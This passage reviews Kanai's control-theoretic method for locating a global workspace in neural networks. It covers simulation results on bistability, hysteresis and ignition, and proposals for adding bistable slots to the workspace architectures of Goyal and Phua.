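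Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, proposed a way to identify which part of a network, if any, acts as a workspace. The method uses control theory, the mathematics of steering a system through its inputs. To qualify, a group of units must receive activity from the rest of the network and influence the rest in return. It must do both through the same internal patterns. Otherwise, the group would take in one kind of information and send out another.

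If z is the candidate's activity, u its input from the rest of the network and y its effect on the rest, the linear version is

z_next = Az + Bu, y = Cz.

Kanai calculates which patterns in z past inputs can produce, and which patterns have effects on later outputs. Combining the two gives Q, the total strength of what passes through the candidate:

Q = capacity × alignment.

Capacity is the strength the candidate would have if the incoming and outgoing patterns matched as well as possible. Alignment is the fraction of capacity that the candidate achieves, between 0 and 1.

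The simplest case has one incoming pattern, one outgoing pattern and a single time step. Alignment is then the cosine of the angle between the two patterns. It rises from 0.09 at 85 degrees to 0.87 at 30 degrees, so the group passes on about ten times as much, even though it receives input just as strongly and its outputs are no more sensitive. Kanai suggests that ignition is a rapid increase in alignment, which can depend on the state of the network or the strength of an input.

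To test the measure, Kanai built a network of 64 units with a four-unit workspace hidden in it. He also included groups that resembled a workspace in some respects, such as a densely connected hub and a group of two units that mainly received signals and two that mainly sent them. The combined score multiplies capacity and alignment by measures of how many independent patterns pass through and how widely they connect the specialist modules.

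| Group of four units | Capacity | Alignment | Effective number of patterns | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden workspace | 3.70 | 0.98 | 3.8 | 3.24 |
| Dense hub | 2.88 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Separate receivers and senders | 2.78 | 0.145 | 3.0 | 0.245 |

The hub could pass on only one pattern, while the separate receivers and senders had little in common. A simpler measure that ignored the internal connection rated the mixture of receivers and senders above the real workspace. The combined score ranked the workspace first among all 635,376 possible groups of four. A faster search found all four workspace units in 45 of 50 other networks of the same kind.

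These tests show that the method can find the type of workspace it was designed to find. They don't show that such a workspace ignites, since this network is linear. Kanai therefore added nonlinear simulations. In one, a gate opens a route when activity is high enough, so medium inputs get through but very small ones barely do. Transmission is strongest at an input of about 1.05 and about a quarter weaker at an input of 2, because the activity saturates. The gate responds steeply, but a steep response can occur with only one stable state.

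Another simulation has two stable states, with the route either open or closed. The route opens when an increasing external drive reaches +0.305 and closes when a decreasing drive reaches −0.305. With no drive, the combined score is 0.002 if the route was previously closed and 1.25 if it was previously open. This is clear hysteresis in an artificial workspace. However, the bistable part is the context that controls the route, and an open route could still carry a weak content weakly. To show all-or-none access to a content, a simulation would have to vary the strength of that content while keeping the context fixed.

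The model also leaves out competition between contents. In one simulation, the group of units that serves as the workspace changes as the sensory context shifts from visual to auditory, but Kanai points out that contents do not compete to be carried by those units.

Kanai's method may be easier to apply to artificial networks than to brains, because researchers can calculate directly how each unit affects the others. In one nonlinear simulation, the method used only recorded activity and ranked the hidden workspace 36,319th out of 58,905 groups after 500 observations and first after 32,000. In recordings from four macaques, the combined score for groups of four sites about doubled under deep anesthesia, because strong, slow activity raised capacity by more than alignment fell. A high combined score is therefore not enough to establish conscious access, and Kanai recommends examining its components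 separately.

### Giving a slot two stable states

The slots of Goyal and colleagues already have a possible route to bistability. In their detailed algorithms, the attention that writes to the slots reads from the slots as well as the modules, so a slot can partly copy itself. Suppose both gates stay at 0.5, and v is the strength with which a number m in the slot copies itself. With u as the contribution from the modules, the update becomes

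m_new = 0.5m + 0.5 tanh(vm + u).

This has the same form as the bistable neuron of Vecoven and colleagues, so without input it has two stable states only if v is above 1. The equations of the full workspace allow such self-copying but don't guarantee it, so researchers would have to search a trained network for fixed points to find out whether it is bistable.

The softmax could also let new content displace what the slot already holds. Suppose v is 1.5 when the slot gives 90 percent of its attention to itself. If a module with a well-matched key reduces this share to 50 percent, v falls to about 0.83, the two stable states disappear, and the new content can replace the old. A weaker competing input that leaves v well above 1 might fail to do so.

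Like the three-bit network, this slot would be a latch without a resting state. To imitate ignition, it would need a stable resting state, inhibition between slots, and some process to end the active state. The S-shaped curve of the single self-exciting unit can provide the resting state.

A simpler change is to make top-k selection favor the modules it has already chosen. In the three-module example, suppose each current winner gets a bonus of 0.05 added to its score. C would then have to score more than 1.06 to replace B, and B would return only when C fell below 0.96. The winners would also stay selected if all the scores fell to zero. This creates hysteresis in the selection but does not preserve the content, because a selected module whose activity had faded would have nothing left to broadcast.

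Little research has tested whether bistability would make an artificial workspace more useful. Goyal and colleagues compared workspaces with and without memory, and Kanai's bistable example does not perform a task. The best evidence of a benefit comes from other recurrent networks, in which Vecoven and colleagues found that bistable neurons improved memory over hundreds of steps. This supports using bistability to store information for a long time, which is only part of what a workspace does.

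Bistability could also make the slots more resistant to noise. When Phua added noise directly to the slots of the workspace agent, the agent's accuracy fell from 100 to 75 percent at a noise level of 4 percent of the signal. A bistable slot could remove some of this noise by returning to its stable state. With v = 1.5, a small disturbance shrinks by about 30 percent per step, so about a sixth of it remains after five steps. However, the slot would need those steps before the agent used its content, and it would lose gradations, because a value of 0.5 would also move towards the stable state at 0.86.

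Bistability may not be necessary for robustness to noise either. Another of Phua's agents, which had a module for monitoring its own state, stayed above 75 percent accuracy with noise at 50 percent of the signal. A control version with that module switched off was also robust, so the cause of the robustness is unclear. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical workspaces, some with v held below 1 and others with v held above 1, and compare their accuracy as noise, delays and competing inputs increase.
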